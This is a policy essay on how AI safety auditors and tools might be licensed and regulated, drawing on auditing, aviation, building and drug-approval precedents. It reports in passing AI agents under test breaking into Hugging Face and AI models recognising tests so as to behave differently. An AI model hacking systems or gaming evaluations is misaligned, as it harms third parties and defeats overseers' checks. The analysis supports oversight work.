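Many of the people with the right skills already work for AI companies. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, warn that testers from these companies may still own shares they can't sell yet. AB 1405 deals with part of the problem by barring people from auditing work for which they had material responsibility at the same company in the previous 12 months, or if they have a financial interest that could reasonably be expected to affect their judgement. These rules are sensible, but in a small field they could disqualify a large share of the people who understand a particular model.

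AI could do some of the work, as it did when METR investigated an attack by OpenAI's agents in 2026. This may ease the shortage, though auditors would need a way to check whether the AI had missed or misread something important.

### Who gets a licence

A licence can also protect established testers from new competitors. California's fee could have this effect, though its register otherwise looks easy to join. AB 1405 lets the state charge auditors up to the reasonable cost of running the scheme. If the scheme cost $5 million a year and the state recovered all of it from 500 auditors, each would pay $10,000. If only 50 registered, each would pay $100,000, a serious obstacle for a three-person firm. The state could avoid this by charging less than the full cost.

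The higher IVO status may be harder for newcomers to get, because applicants have to demonstrate competence and the easiest way to do that is to point to past audits. If the agency treats a long record as the main evidence, new firms will face the same problem as toolmakers who are asked for a previous government customer before they have won their first.

Credit rating also shows the risks of licensing testers. For decades, American rules required certain investors to rely on ratings from agencies that the securities regulator had recognised. Until Congress changed the process in 2006, an agency's chance of recognition depended largely on whether investors already used its ratings widely. New agencies found it hard to become widely used without recognition, and a few large ones dominated the market. Official approval therefore limited competition without preventing the inflated ratings that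 contributed to the 2008 financial crisis.

A practical test would be a fairer way to admit newcomers. The agency could give every applicant the same AI system with ten hidden faults and count how many each one found. A firm founded last month could pass even if a famous one failed. But the agency would have to prepare new systems regularly, and it would learn little from the test about how an applicant handles an uncooperative client.

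AB 1405 treats accountants differently. Licensed accountants and their firms satisfy its rules on reports and independence if they follow their own profession's standards and their reports cover the required subjects. The state's accountancy board investigates complaints. The exemption avoids giving accountants two sets of similar rules, and their profession has long experience of auditing. But the exemption also covers the requirement to assign people with the right specialised skills, so a lot depends on whether the board can tell when an audit team didn't understand the AI system it audited.

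Developers will also help shape the criteria for the firms that check them. SB 813 requires the state's working groups to include engineers from competing AI companies as well as AI safety experts. The engineers know things that officials don't, and rivals may watch each other. But the companies share an interest in cheap, undemanding audits.

### Dependence on the client

A qualified tester may still hesitate to criticise the company that pays it. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies so that they can keep working with them. Koivula and Tlaie cite Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron. It earned millions in consulting fees from Enron and overlooked signs of the fraud that later led to Enron's collapse.

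Testers can depend on developers for more than payment. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and METR investigated. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reports that METR used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models in the investigation. The model METR used was from the same family as one that took part in the attack.

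An investigator that needs $400,000 of help from the company it is investigating can do only as much work as that company is willing to support. Using a related model adds a technical risk, because it may share the faults the investigators are looking for. This doesn't show that METR went easy on OpenAI. Its published account described how hundreds of agents had joined the attack, which was unflattering to the company.

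SB 813 requires IVOs to have no "operational or management dependence" on the companies they assess. The agency will have to decide whether free use of a company's models counts as dependence. If it does, some non-profits may be unable to afford large investigations unless somebody else pays. If it doesn't, an IVO could meet the requirement and still need its client's help to do the work.

Testers also depend on what a company's staff will tell them. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, and one said former colleagues were now afraid to speak, according to CNBC. OpenAI disputed their account. Whoever is right, testers will learn less if employees think they could be fired for answering questions. AB 1405 protects an auditor's staff when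 they report misconduct by the auditor, but the people who know most about a model work for the developer.

California bars an IVO from accepting a fee that depends on its findings, but a client can still reward a lenient auditor by hiring it again. Suppose an audit costs $2 million a year, and each year the client has a 90% chance of keeping a lenient auditor but only a 50% chance of keeping a strict one. On average, the lenient auditor can expect nine more audits and the strict one can expect one. Being strict therefore costs the auditor about $16 million in future fees.

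The final version of AB 1405 also has looser limits on auditors taking jobs with their clients. An earlier version would have barred an auditor from working for a client for 12 months after an audit. The final version bars the people doing an audit from seeking or accepting a job with the client only while they are working on the audit.

### The auditor experiment in Gujarat

An experiment in Gujarat, India, tested what happens when factories don't choose or pay their own auditors. Factories there with a high potential to pollute had to hire a private auditor to measure their emissions and report to the state's pollution regulator. The auditors already needed the regulator's approval, so this was a system of licensed testers, but each factory chose and paid its own.

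Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan describe the experiment in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They worked with the regulator for two years and divided 473 factories at random into two groups. The 240 factories in the control group kept hiring auditors as before.

The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each of the other 233 factories and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers repeated the measurements at some of these factories soon after the audit. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were closer to the engineers'.

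The old system turned out to be largely corrupt. Auditors in the control group reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine dust from chimneys. The engineers measured the true figure at 59%. So at least 52 of every 100 factories broke the limit but were reported as complying. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, as you would expect if auditors were choosing numbers that would pass.

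Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met a pollution standard. Some auditors worked in both groups at the same time, and they reported more honestly where the new rules applied. This is strong evidence that the auditors could already measure pollution correctly and that the old incentives had kept them from reporting it honestly, so stricter licensing exams would have done little to help.

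The factories also cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations on average, roughly enough to move a factory from the 50th percentile to the 42nd. Most of the reduction came from the factories with the highest emissions, which risked the harshest penalties.

The researchers introduced the changes together, so they can't say exactly how much each one contributed. Random assignment and central payment remove the auditor's reason to please the factory, but an auditor with a fixed fee and no supervision might save money by doing very little. The repeat measurements and the bonus for accuracy gave auditors a reason to do the work properly. A state that copied only the random assignment might therefore get a much smaller benefit.

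The experiment is good evidence about incentives in AI auditing, but some AI audits are harder to repeat than a pollution measurement. An engineer can measure the dust from a chimney again a few weeks later and expect a similar result. A second tester could repeat an automated test of a content filter even more easily, if the developer kept the version the first tester used. But nobody can repeat an investigation of how a developer's managers responded to a warning, because the managers have already heard the questions and prepared their answers. Red-team exercises fall in between because a second team could attack the same model but might honestly find different faults.

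Random assignment would also be harder with so few developers and testers. Gujarat had hundreds of similar factories, whereas an auditor may need months to understand one company's AI systems. Changing auditors every year would waste that knowledge. The state could instead assign each auditor for a single three-year term, which neither the auditor nor the developer could extend or end early without the state's permission. The auditor would have time to learn, and a harsh report in the first year wouldn't affect its income in the second. Developers would still worry about sharing secrets with a firm they hadn't chosen, particularly one that might work for a rival next.

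California's experts have recommended only that the state consider assigning auditors. Even an honest audit might change little under the current laws, because neither AB 1405 nor SB 813 requires a California developer to act on a bad one. Gujarat's regulator, by contrast, could shut down a factory after a bad report.

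## Rules that set the result and leave the method open

A licensed tester still needs a standard to test against. The law can name the safety method a developer must use, set a result the developer must reach, or require the developer to draw up a plan and defend it. This choice determines whether a developer can adopt a new tool and still comply.

### One requirement written three ways

Suppose a state wants to stop chatbots from explaining how to make nerve agents. A prescriptive rule would name the method:

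> The developer shall run Filter X on every request and every answer.

A performance-based rule would set the result and leave the method to the developer:

> The chatbot shall give a harmful answer to fewer than 1 in 1,000 harmful requests.

A management-based rule would ask for a reasoned plan:

> The developer shall identify how people might get harmful answers, choose safeguards, explain why they are enough, and revise the plan after any failure.

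Suppose researchers find a way to alter the model so that it can't give these instructions. If the law names Filter X, the developer has to keep running the filter, so it will buy the new technique only as an addition, if at all. If the law sets a maximum rate, the developer can drop the filter as soon as the altered model passes the test. If the law requires a plan, the developer can switch once it can explain why the new technique is enough, even if nobody has built a good test yet.

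| Rule | New tools it lets in | What the regulator must be able to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Names Filter X | None as a replacement for the filter | Whether Filter X works, and whether developers run it |
| Sets a maximum rate | Any that pass the test | How often the chatbot gives harmful answers |
| Requires a plan | Any the developer can justify | Whether the reasoning and evidence are good enough |

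*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) suggests that standards bodies require a certain level of resistance to jailbreaking (talking a model out of its restrictions) but leave open how to achieve it, because the best technique will probably change.

Checking a result takes many tests when failures are rare. To be 95% confident that the chatbot fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 harmful requests, the regulator would have to send about 3,000 of them without getting any harmful answers. For a limit of 1 in a million, it would need about 3 million requests, all different enough to count as separate tests.

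Companies can also cheat on the tests. Limits on car exhaust are performance-based, and Volkswagen appeared to meet them by fitting software that recognised the official test and cut emissions only during it. AI models can detect tests too, so a regulator would have to make its test look like ordinary use.

Real rules often fall between these types. Ofcom's criteria for age checks, for example, set a result but attach no number to it.

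### How aviation accepts an unlisted method

An equivalence clause lets a regulator keep a list of approved methods and still accept an unlisted one that works just as well. European aviation has long worked this way. The EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, publishes "acceptable means of compliance" for many of its rules, and an airline can follow the published method or propose an "alternative means of compliance".

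Suppose a rule requires cabin crew to be able to handle a fire, the published method is a classroom course, and an airline wants to use virtual reality instead. The airline sends its national aviation authority a full description of its method, including any changes to its manuals, and an assessment showing that the method satisfies the rule. The authority studies the documents and inspects the airline if it thinks that necessary. The airline can't start using the method until the authority approves it.

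If the authority accepts the method, it notifies the airline, sends the details to EASA and informs the other member states. A second airline needs its own approval to use the same method, but its authority can consult the earlier decision instead of starting from scratch.

The airline has to show that it satisfies the rule, without having to match the classroom course. This avoids judging a new method by how closely it agrees with an old and imperfect one. It works only because there is a rule behind the published method. If an AI law simply required Filter X, the regulator could compare a new technique only with Filter X.

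The airline still pays for the evidence and waits for an answer, while a rival that follows the published method does neither. An equivalence clause therefore reduces but does not remove the advantage of listed methods. A small toolmaker might need a large customer to apply on its behalf.

An equivalence clause also differs from an exemption, because the applicant must still show that an alternative achieves the same result. An exemption removes the requirement altogether. *Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024), which proposes licensing advanced AI on the model of aircraft certification, notes that Boeing persuaded the US aviation regulator in 2014 to exempt the 737 MAX from one of the regulator's requirements.

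### The wording of the EU code

The EU's AI Act requires companies that make the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as help with biological weapons. The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) describes one way to comply.

Signing the code is voluntary. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so according to the European Commission it has to show that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties by "alternative adequate means". The think tank interface calls the code "more or less a manual" for compliance and says it shows how the Commission will probably interpret the Act. A company that doesn't sign has to guess what evidence the Commission will accept. Even for signatories, the code states that following it isn't "conclusive evidence of compliance".

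The code's general passage on new methods is in its recitals, the introductory paragraphs that explain its aims. Signatories agree that when companies can show "equal or superior safety or security outcomes through alternative means that achieve greater efficiency", these innovations advance the state of the art and merit "consideration for wider adoption".

This is much weaker than the aviation clause. It names nobody to apply to and sets no procedure, and nobody has to accept a method just because it merits consideration. The mention of efficiency is also odd, because the passage, read literally, doesn't cover a monitor that catches more dangerous actions but costs more to run.

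The code is more definite about protecting models from theft. It lists specific security measures, and a company that departs from one must adopt an alternative that achieves the same objective. This equivalence clause works, probably because security experts already agree fairly well on the objectives.

Another part of the code may help new tools more than the passage about innovation does. Signatories recognise that they will often have to use "at least the state of the art", unless they can conclusively rule out a risk with something less advanced. They also have to reassess their safety frameworks at least once a year after a model goes on the market. If a new monitor became the state of the art, a developer that kept an outdated one couldn't rely on the code for protection. The new monitor's maker would then gain customers who needed to keep up, as well as those who were free to switch.

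But somebody has to decide what the state of the art is. In a statement reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting asked the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 people. They also proposed reviewing the code regularly, for example every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases. Without enough staff, officials may assume that the state of the art is whatever the code already describes, and the flexible wording would make little difference.

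### Safety cases as a route to approval

A safety case is a document in which a developer argues that its system is safe enough. A reviewer then looks for flaws in the argument. According to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024), these documents spread after accidents between the 1960s and 1980s, when critics said that detailed design rules didn't make companies assess safety comprehensively. In nuclear power and rail, regulators often have to approve a safety case before they grant a licence.

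A developer can use a new tool as evidence in a safety case without getting the tool approved separately. The developer of a hospital agent might argue that a monitor stops most harmful actions, that a nurse has to confirm any action the monitor lets through, and that the agent has no access to drug orders. If a better monitor becomes available, the developer changes the part of the argument about the monitor and shows that the conclusion still holds.

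Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case for a very capable model, with the objective of keeping the chance of an event that kills at least 1,000 people below 1 in 10 million a year. The argument is that the model isn't capable enough to cause such harm even if it tried, and the evidence includes capability tests, red-teaming and expert advice on where to set the limits. The case allows for some improvement in the model's abilities after release, but the developer must write a new case if the model improves by more than that.

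Nobody could confirm that figure by observation. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10 million a year would take about 30 million years of operation without such an event. The reviewer has to judge whether the argument justifies the number, and a precise number can make a weak argument look stronger than it is.

Safety cases give developers more freedom than specific rules do to use methods that regulators haven't heard of, and more reason to invent new ones. They also leave the search for good methods to developers, who usually know more than the regulator. But Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that specific rules are easier for outsiders to scrutinise, simpler to enforce consistently and often cheaper to follow. Either approach can fail against a determined company, because a rule may have a loophole and a reviewer may accept a bad argument or favour a company the agency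 works with every day.

Buhl and colleagues think safety cases are more suitable when experts don't know which actions reduce the risk, rules are hard to change, and developers know much more than officials. High stakes and a small number of wealthy developers strengthen the argument for them. Companies that build the most advanced models fit this description well, but the thousands of hospitals that buy ordinary AI agents don't. A shared test with a pass mark would probably serve the hospitals better than thousands of long documents.

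There is little empirical evidence that safety cases prevent accidents. Buhl and colleagues report that most practitioners consider them effective, while critics say they give false assurance because few people can write or review them well. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, describe the debate about safety cases for the most advanced AI as still "nascent".

In September 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring safety cases before large training runs. No finished model exists at that stage, so the evidence has to come from smaller models and from the safeguards around the training. OpenAI had gathered such evidence a month earlier. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that the company delayed its largest planned run while it studied smaller runs, checked its safeguards and looked for more evidence that the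 model would behave as intended.

In August, OpenAI decided for itself how much evidence was enough. A legal requirement would improve on this most if an outside reviewer made that decision. The requirement would also create demand for tools that monitor models during training, which few rules now require. OpenAI has a commercial interest in such a requirement, because a large company can afford a team to write safety cases and a smaller rival may struggle to.

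### Disclosure and verification in California

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, but lets them choose their methods. They must also report serious incidents to the state. They face penalties of up to $1 million per violation, including for failing to follow their own frameworks.

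*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report by Singer and colleagues for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, presents SB 53 as a response to a dilemma. If the state acts before it has enough evidence, it may entrench policies that don't work, and if it waits, it may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to produce that evidence by letting companies design their own safeguards and letting government bodies check their claims.

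Rules that set the result and leave the method open allow almost any new tool, because no official has to accept it first. A developer can also use the same practices under several laws. For example, OpenAI (2026) published a framework in May that explains how its practices fit both SB 53 and the EU code. Those practices are still based on its existing safety policy.

The state can punish a developer for breaking its own safety framework more easily than for writing a weak one. Suppose one developer promises that its monitor will stop 95% of dangerous actions, and the monitor stops only 90%. Another promises to "consider monitoring where appropriate" and does almost nothing. The first may have broken the law, while the second has probably kept to its framework. Developers could respond by writing vague frameworks that give the state little to verify.

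Singer and colleagues expect early choices, including how detailed the frameworks should be, to shape California's approach for years. They call the law a critical first step, but think the state needs stronger evaluators and better information about serious incidents. Some contributors have since moved to organisations with a stake in these choices. One writer now works for the California office that receives incident reports, another works for Anthropic, and a member of the advisory group has joined OpenAI.

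SB 53 does less for a toolmaker looking for customers. The law doesn't block its product, but it provides no seal that a cautious buyer could rely on. Published frameworks and incident reports could eventually show which tools work, if companies describe the tools in enough detail.

### When principles should become rules

Schuett and colleagues argue that a law should be no more specific than people's knowledge of the risk allows. They would ask four questions, whose answers can differ within one law: how well experts understand the risk, whether it is clear how to reduce it, how much companies need legal certainty, and how closely companies' interests match the public's.

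Reporting requirements could already be quite specific, because officials know roughly what information they need. Requirements for dangerous capability tests should stay flexible, because testers are still learning how to bring out everything a model can do. Security requirements fall somewhere between the two in how specific they can be.

They recommend starting with broad principles, supervising developers closely and hiring more experts, then adding detail as good practice emerges. A more prescriptive approach might be better if three conditions held:

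- Effective safety measures exist, and officials can describe them precisely.
- People outside the leading AI companies, such as academics, can develop safety measures about as well as the companies can.
- Legal certainty is a major aim of the policy.

In 2024 they thought these conditions generally didn't hold. The conditions mention outsiders because a specific rule gives developers less incentive to invent, which matters less if others are inventing too. But this overlooks that outsiders need customers. A rule that names one company's monitor would take customers away from an independent company, even if the independent company had built the best monitor. If outsiders are good inventors, that is also a reason to keep the market open to them.

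Rules can become less specific over time. American nuclear regulators began with detailed requirements and moved towards broader principles from the 1990s. The detailed rules hadn't prevented the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, and many people thought them too burdensome. Schuett and colleagues point out that nuclear regulators, unlike AI regulators, initially knew more than the industry.

Buhl's paper and Schuett's reach similar conclusions, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it may seem because they share three authors and both come largely from the Centre for the Governance of AI. Both also depend on officials being able to judge a company's methods even when they couldn't have written the rules themselves. Schuett and colleagues say judging methods is much easier than writing rules. This may be the most important assumption in the case for flexible rules, and there are good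 reasons to doubt it.

### When nobody can measure the result

A regulator can't enforce a result that nobody can measure. American rules for commercial space launches limit the expected number of casualties from hazards such as falling debris, toxic gas and explosions to 0.0001 per launch, or one casualty in 10,000 launches. The limit makes sense because engineers can estimate where debris will land and how many people live there. Salvador doubts that anyone can calculate AI risks with similar precision, because people have little experience of the harms and the models keep changing.

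He doesn't think this alone rules out approval, because a regulator might manage without exact probabilities. He is more worried about what aircraft regulators call the certification basis, the full list of requirements a product must meet. Each requirement for aircraft addresses a known danger. For example, pilots might become incapacitated in flight, so a flight attendant must have an emergency way to enter the cockpit. If the list doesn't cover a danger, an aircraft can meet every requirement and still be unsafe.

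One problem with such a list for AI is that its tests go out of date. Salvador thinks enough money and staff could solve this, since aviation regulators already maintain thousands of detailed requirements.

Regulators can write a requirement only for a harm they have thought of. They also tend to assume that future accidents will be no worse than past ones, which Salvador calls the "Lucretius problem".

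*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that staff who used a new long-running model saw failures that the company's existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests based on what it had learned, and added monitoring of the model's whole course of action before restoring limited use. A rule that required the model to pass the old tests wouldn't have caught these failures, while one that required a safety plan might have, but only if the plan included monitoring the model in use.

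Even a complete list of safeguards might not make a system safe, because safeguards can fail together. Suppose a chatbot has three, and each misses 1% of attacks. If their failures are independent, about one attack in a million gets past all three. If the same attacks defeat all three, as many as one in 100 could get through, 10,000 times as many. Testing each safeguard separately would give the same scores in both cases.

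Salvador concludes that specifying the certification basis is unlikely to succeed without much more research. His objection is strongest for rare disasters. But a regulator can measure how often a filter blocks harmless questions, or how often a monitor stops a known type of forbidden action, so it could set limits on those results now.

### New Zealand's leaky buildings

New Zealand's housing shows what can happen when officials can't tell whether a new method will achieve the required result. In the early 1990s the country replaced prescriptive building rules with a performance-based code. Outside walls had to keep out water that could damage the building, but builders could choose how. They could follow an official "acceptable solution" or propose an alternative. A local council, or a private certifier hired by the owner, decided whether the plans complied.

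Officials and certifiers approved thousands of houses in a fashionable Mediterranean style. Many had narrow eaves or none, and a smooth outer coating fixed to the timber frame with no gap for water to drain. A change to the national timber standard also allowed untreated pine, and from the mid-1990s builders used it for many of the frames.

Water got in around windows, joints and balconies and couldn't drain or dry out, so the untreated frames rotted, often for years before owners noticed. In 2009 the accounting firm PwC estimated for the government that about 42,000 homes were affected, with a plausible range of 22,000 to 89,000. It put the total cost at NZ$11.3 billion, or about NZ$270,000 per home. Many builders had gone out of business by then, so much of the cost fell on owners and councils.

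The code required a reasonable result, but it takes years to learn whether a wall will stay dry, and an official has to decide from drawings and a few site visits. Private certifiers also depended on fees from the people whose buildings they approved. The performance-based code was one cause, along with poor workmanship and cheap designs.

By 2004 the government had brought back treated timber for most house frames and published a more detailed acceptable solution, which required a drained gap behind the cladding of riskier designs. It also required the bodies that approve buildings to be accredited. But it kept the performance-based code, so builders can still propose alternatives.

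Like a wall, a monitor for rare sabotage can look sound on the day of approval and fail unnoticed for years. But AI systems face deliberate attackers who, unlike rain, look for new ways in. A software company can also replace a bad monitor on every system within days, much faster than anyone could replace the rotten walls in many houses.

### Whether naming the method would be safer

Defenders of flexible rules can reply that prescriptive rules require the same missing knowledge. A regulator that requires a particular filter has to know that the filter works, and it can't know that if nobody can measure harmful answers reliably. Checking that a company uses the filter is easier than measuring harmful answers, but it doesn't show whether the filter reduces them.

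New Zealand's experience partly supports this reply. The timber standard explicitly allowed untreated pine, so part of the disaster came from a method that the experts had approved. A wrong rule can also do more damage than a wrong individual decision, because everyone who follows it makes the same mistake.

A regulator can know that an established method works without being able to predict how well a new one will. Builders had used treated timber for decades and the frames had lasted, so officials could require it even if they couldn't calculate how long a new design would take to rot. A long record can therefore justify a prescriptive rule where a performance-based rule would require officials to make predictions they can't.

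Few AI safety tools have such a record. A filter that worked well against last year's attacks may do badly against this year's, so past experience with it is a less reliable guide than experience with timber. The reply is therefore stronger for AI filters and monitors than for buildings. It is weaker for ordinary security measures, such as limiting who can copy a model, because they have a longer record and the EU code already lists what to do.

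When a rule sets a result that is hard to measure, every official who approves a product has to understand the method the applicant chose, whereas a rule that names a method needs only one expert committee to understand it. New Zealand left that judgement to dozens of councils and private certifiers. An AI regulator could avoid this by having one well-staffed body decide on unlisted methods and publish its reasons, much as aviation authorities share their decisions with each other.

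It could also require a few simple safeguards whatever method the developer chooses. Treated timber would have made the frames last longer once they got wet, even though it wouldn't have stopped the walls from leaking. For an AI agent, complete records of its actions and a reliable way to switch it off could similarly limit the harm if a monitor didn't work, and the records would help investigators find out why it failed.

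## Provisional approval, trials and expiry dates

When officials can't tell in advance whether a new safety tool works, they can provisionally approve its use for a limited time or on a limited scale while somebody gathers the evidence for a final decision.

Provisional approval of an agent monitor might allow only ten hospitals to use it and require them to record what it stops and what it misses, and to send the records to the approving body. The body would have to decide by a fixed date whether to grant full approval, and the provisional approval would expire automatically if it hadn't decided by then. Without automatic expiry, a maker with disappointing results would gain from submitting them late.

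### A six-month trial in numbers

Suppose a new monitor has an even chance of working. Used in every hospital, it would prevent 2 harms a month if it works and cause 10 a month if it doesn't, because staff would trust it and stop checking the AI agents themselves. Six months of use shows whether it works, and the approver then allows it everywhere or withdraws it.

At full scale, the untested monitor is equally likely to prevent 2 harms a month or to cause 10, so on average it causes 4 more than it prevents. Immediate approval therefore causes an average of 24 net harms in the first six months. Over the following year, the monitor prevents 24 harms if it works, which is an average gain of 12. A six-month trial at one-tenth of full scale has the same later gain but causes an average of only 2.4 net harms.

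| Choice | First six months | Next twelve months | Expected harms prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve at full scale | −24 | +12 | −12 |
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Trial at one-tenth scale | −2.4 | +12 | +9.6 |

The trial is still risky. If the monitor works, the trial and the year after it prevent about 25 harms. If the monitor doesn't work, the trial causes 6 harms that waiting would have avoided.

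Waiting has no value here because nobody learns anything from it. A six-month laboratory test that gave the same answer as the trial, without exposing any patients, would be worth more than the trial, at 12 harms prevented. If the test took longer than about eight and a half months, the trial would be the better choice.

A smaller trial is safer only if it still produces an answer in time. If a trial at one-twentieth of full scale took a year to produce one, the expected gain would fall to 3.6.

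The example also shows why the permission should expire. Suppose the approver decides six months late. If hospitals stop using the monitor until then, the expected gain is 3.6. If the ten hospitals keep using it, the gain is only 1.2. If every hospital adopts the monitor after six months and nobody ever looks at the results, the expected outcome is a loss of about 50 harms.

But automatic expiry is sometimes the worse default. If the monitor had more than a five in six chance of working, using it before the results came in would prevent more harm than it caused on average, so stopping its use because an official was late would increase the expected harm.

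### What a small trial can't show

If a tool has no failures in a trial of n independent uses, one can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 3/n. A tool with failure rate p has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of completing the trial without a failure, and this chance drops to 5% when p is about 3/n.

After 300 sessions without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1 in 100. At that rate, if hospitals ran a million sessions a year, there would be 10,000 failures. This estimate also assumes that later sessions resemble those in the trial, but an attacker might ignore a monitor until it protects something worth attacking.

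Small trials provide almost no evidence about rare catastrophes. If a tool would cause one disaster every ten years at full scale, a six-month trial at one-tenth of that scale would have about a 0.5% chance of revealing the problem. Evaluators would need 600 such trials without a disaster to be 95% confident that the full-scale rate was below one in ten years.

This could reverse the example's result. Suppose a monitor that passed the trial had a 2% chance of later causing one accident with 1,000 harms. Since half of monitors pass, the expected loss would be 10 harms, slightly more than the trial's expected gain of 9.6. Provisional approval is therefore better suited to tools that fail often and visibly than to a tool that is the last defence against a catastrophe.

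### Temporary acceptance of ballast-water systems

The US Coast Guard has tried provisional approval on a large scale. Ships take in water to stay stable and later pump it out, which can release foreign species into a harbour. In 2012 the Coast Guard limited how many living organisms this water could contain, but it hadn't yet approved any equipment for treating it.

The Coast Guard therefore decided to accept some systems temporarily if a foreign government had already approved them. The rule, as published by FindLaw (2025), required their makers to submit the foreign certificate and final test results. The Coast Guard accepted the first nine in April 2013 (Maritime Professional, *USCG Accepts BWTS as Alternate Management Systems*, 2013). The number had reached 56 by July 2016 (U.S. Coast Guard, *Alternate Management Systems (AMS) Program Update, Rev. 1*, 2016).

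A ship could use one of these systems for up to five years after its deadline for meeting the limit. The Coast Guard expected to have approved enough systems by then, but it granted its first full approval only in December 2016. It had fully approved 25 by January 2020, according to Burroughs in *AMS ballast water management system extensions*. He works for ABS, a company that helps shipowners apply for extensions.

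Many of the five-year periods were due to end in 2020. Burroughs wrote that thousands of ships were in the programme and that several had already passed their deadline. The Coast Guard began to consider extensions case by case, but only if the system's maker had started testing for full approval. It seemed unlikely to grant an extension if the process would take more than another year.

Some of the temporarily accepted systems were unlikely to get full approval, because their makers had closed or saw no profit in testing an old model. Shipowners would then have to replace the equipment, which could cost $750,000 or more per ship. Even when a system was approved, owners had to modify the equipment already on board to match the approved version.

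The scheme got treatment equipment into use years before the Coast Guard could approve any. But it set no limit on the number of ships, so by the end a strict deadline would have hurt thousands of owners who had followed the rules. Limiting the number of users therefore reduces harm during a trial and makes the expiry date easier for officials to enforce.

### Early use in England's health service

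NICE advises the health service in England on which treatments and technologies to use. In 2022 it launched "early value assessment", which covers mostly low-risk technologies, many of them digital. An assessment takes about six months. NICE can then recommend a product for use while its maker collects more evidence, recommend it only for research, or reject it.

*NICE's early value assessment* (Lovell, Barnish and colleagues, 2025) reports that NICE had published 21 such assessments by May 2025, and that 19 had led to recommendations for use while further evidence is collected. Makers usually have three years to collect the evidence. They must report their plans within six months and their progress every year, and NICE can withdraw its guidance if they don't.

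Lovell and colleagues, whose university group carries out some of these assessments, worry that the data will be poor. NICE hasn't agreed quality standards with the makers, and a maker that collects weak data faces no clear consequence except a greater risk of rejection at the end. Evidence can also be scarce at the start. When the group assessed seven digital therapies for depression, it could estimate value for money for only three.

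NICE has continued to approve many products this way. In *Learning While Using*, Wong and McArthur counted 12 assessments covering 89 technologies in the year to June 2026. NICE recommended 41 of these technologies for use while their makers gathered evidence. The assessments included AI tools for diagnosis, which shows that a provisional scheme can handle AI software.

No results seem to be available yet on what happens at expiry. No product had completed its evidence collection when Lovell and colleagues wrote, and they expected the first reassessments in 2026.

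A recommendation also didn't guarantee sales, because the health service had no duty to pay for the product. NICE has since added a funding mandate to its new programme for health technology, according to its *Annual report and accounts 25 to 26*. One of the first two topics is AI that helps identify prostate and breast cancer. A similar mandate for AI safety tools would help a small company survive its trial, but it would make a mistaken approval more expensive.

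### Drugs approved on early evidence

The FDA has the longest record of provisional approval. Since 1992 it has granted "accelerated approval" to some drugs for serious diseases, based on an early sign such as a shrinking tumour. The company must then complete a confirmatory trial to show that patients really benefit.

The FDA had granted 344 of these approvals by the end of 2024, counting each use of a drug separately. According to Friends of Cancer Research's *30+ Years of Accelerated Approval*, 189 (55%) had become full approvals, 45 (13%) had been withdrawn and 110 (32%) were still pending. About one in five of the decided cases ended in withdrawal. The advocacy group sees the figures as evidence that the programme works. The median time to full approval was under four years for every type of disease.

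However, the confirmatory trials often finish late. Precision Medicine Online's *With New Authorities, FDA Continuing to Balance Access, Uncertainty in Accelerated Approval* cites an analysis of 104 drugs whose trials were incomplete in late 2022, which found that the trials were on average 20 months past their planned completion date. Dardouri and DiStefano's *The Scale of Prolonged Uncertainty* reports that companies were late with 24 required studies at the start of 2026. Seven were more than a year overdue, and the longest delay was 59 months.

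An accelerated approval doesn't expire automatically, so a company can keep selling its drug while the trial is late. Some delays aren't the company's fault, because once patients can get a drug from their doctor, fewer will join a trial in which they might receive something else. A monitor's trial could be delayed in the same way if any hospital could buy the monitor in the meantime, since few would then agree to be in the comparison group.

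One remedy is to require the company to start the trial before approval. A law passed in December 2022 lets the FDA do this and makes it easier to withdraw a drug if the company doesn't carry out the trial, according to the software vendor IntuitionLabs.

Trial results do seem to affect use. Craven (2025), in *Study finds use of cancer medications declines after withdrawal of accelerated approval*, reports on drugs that lost approval for one use but stayed on sale for another. Doctors could still prescribe them for the old use, but prescriptions fell after the negative trial result. Hospitals might be slower to stop using a monitor, since removing software from every AI agent is more work than changing a prescription.

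### How much testing should come first

A regulator still has to decide how much evidence to require before anyone uses a product. Grennan and Town (2020), in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, estimated the best amount for coronary stents, small tubes that hold heart arteries open. They used hospital data from 2004 to 2013, when the United States required proof that a stent was effective and Europe required only proof that it was safe.

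European doctors had 39 stents to choose from on average, while American doctors had 11. Stents that reached both markets arrived in Europe ten months earlier. But European doctors knew less about the stents they used. Published trials of stents sold only in Europe had 280 patients on average, compared with 1,313 for stents approved in the United States.

To find out whether the extra testing was useful, Grennan and Town examined European hospitals' use of stents while some of those stents were going through American trials. Use of the stents in trials increased and became steadier, while use of the others showed neither change, which suggests that doctors were learning from the trials.

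They then built a model in which a longer trial reduces doctors' uncertainty but delays the stent and costs its maker $1.6 million a month. The table gives their estimate, in dollars, of how much worse a stent turned out than doctors had expected when they chose it.

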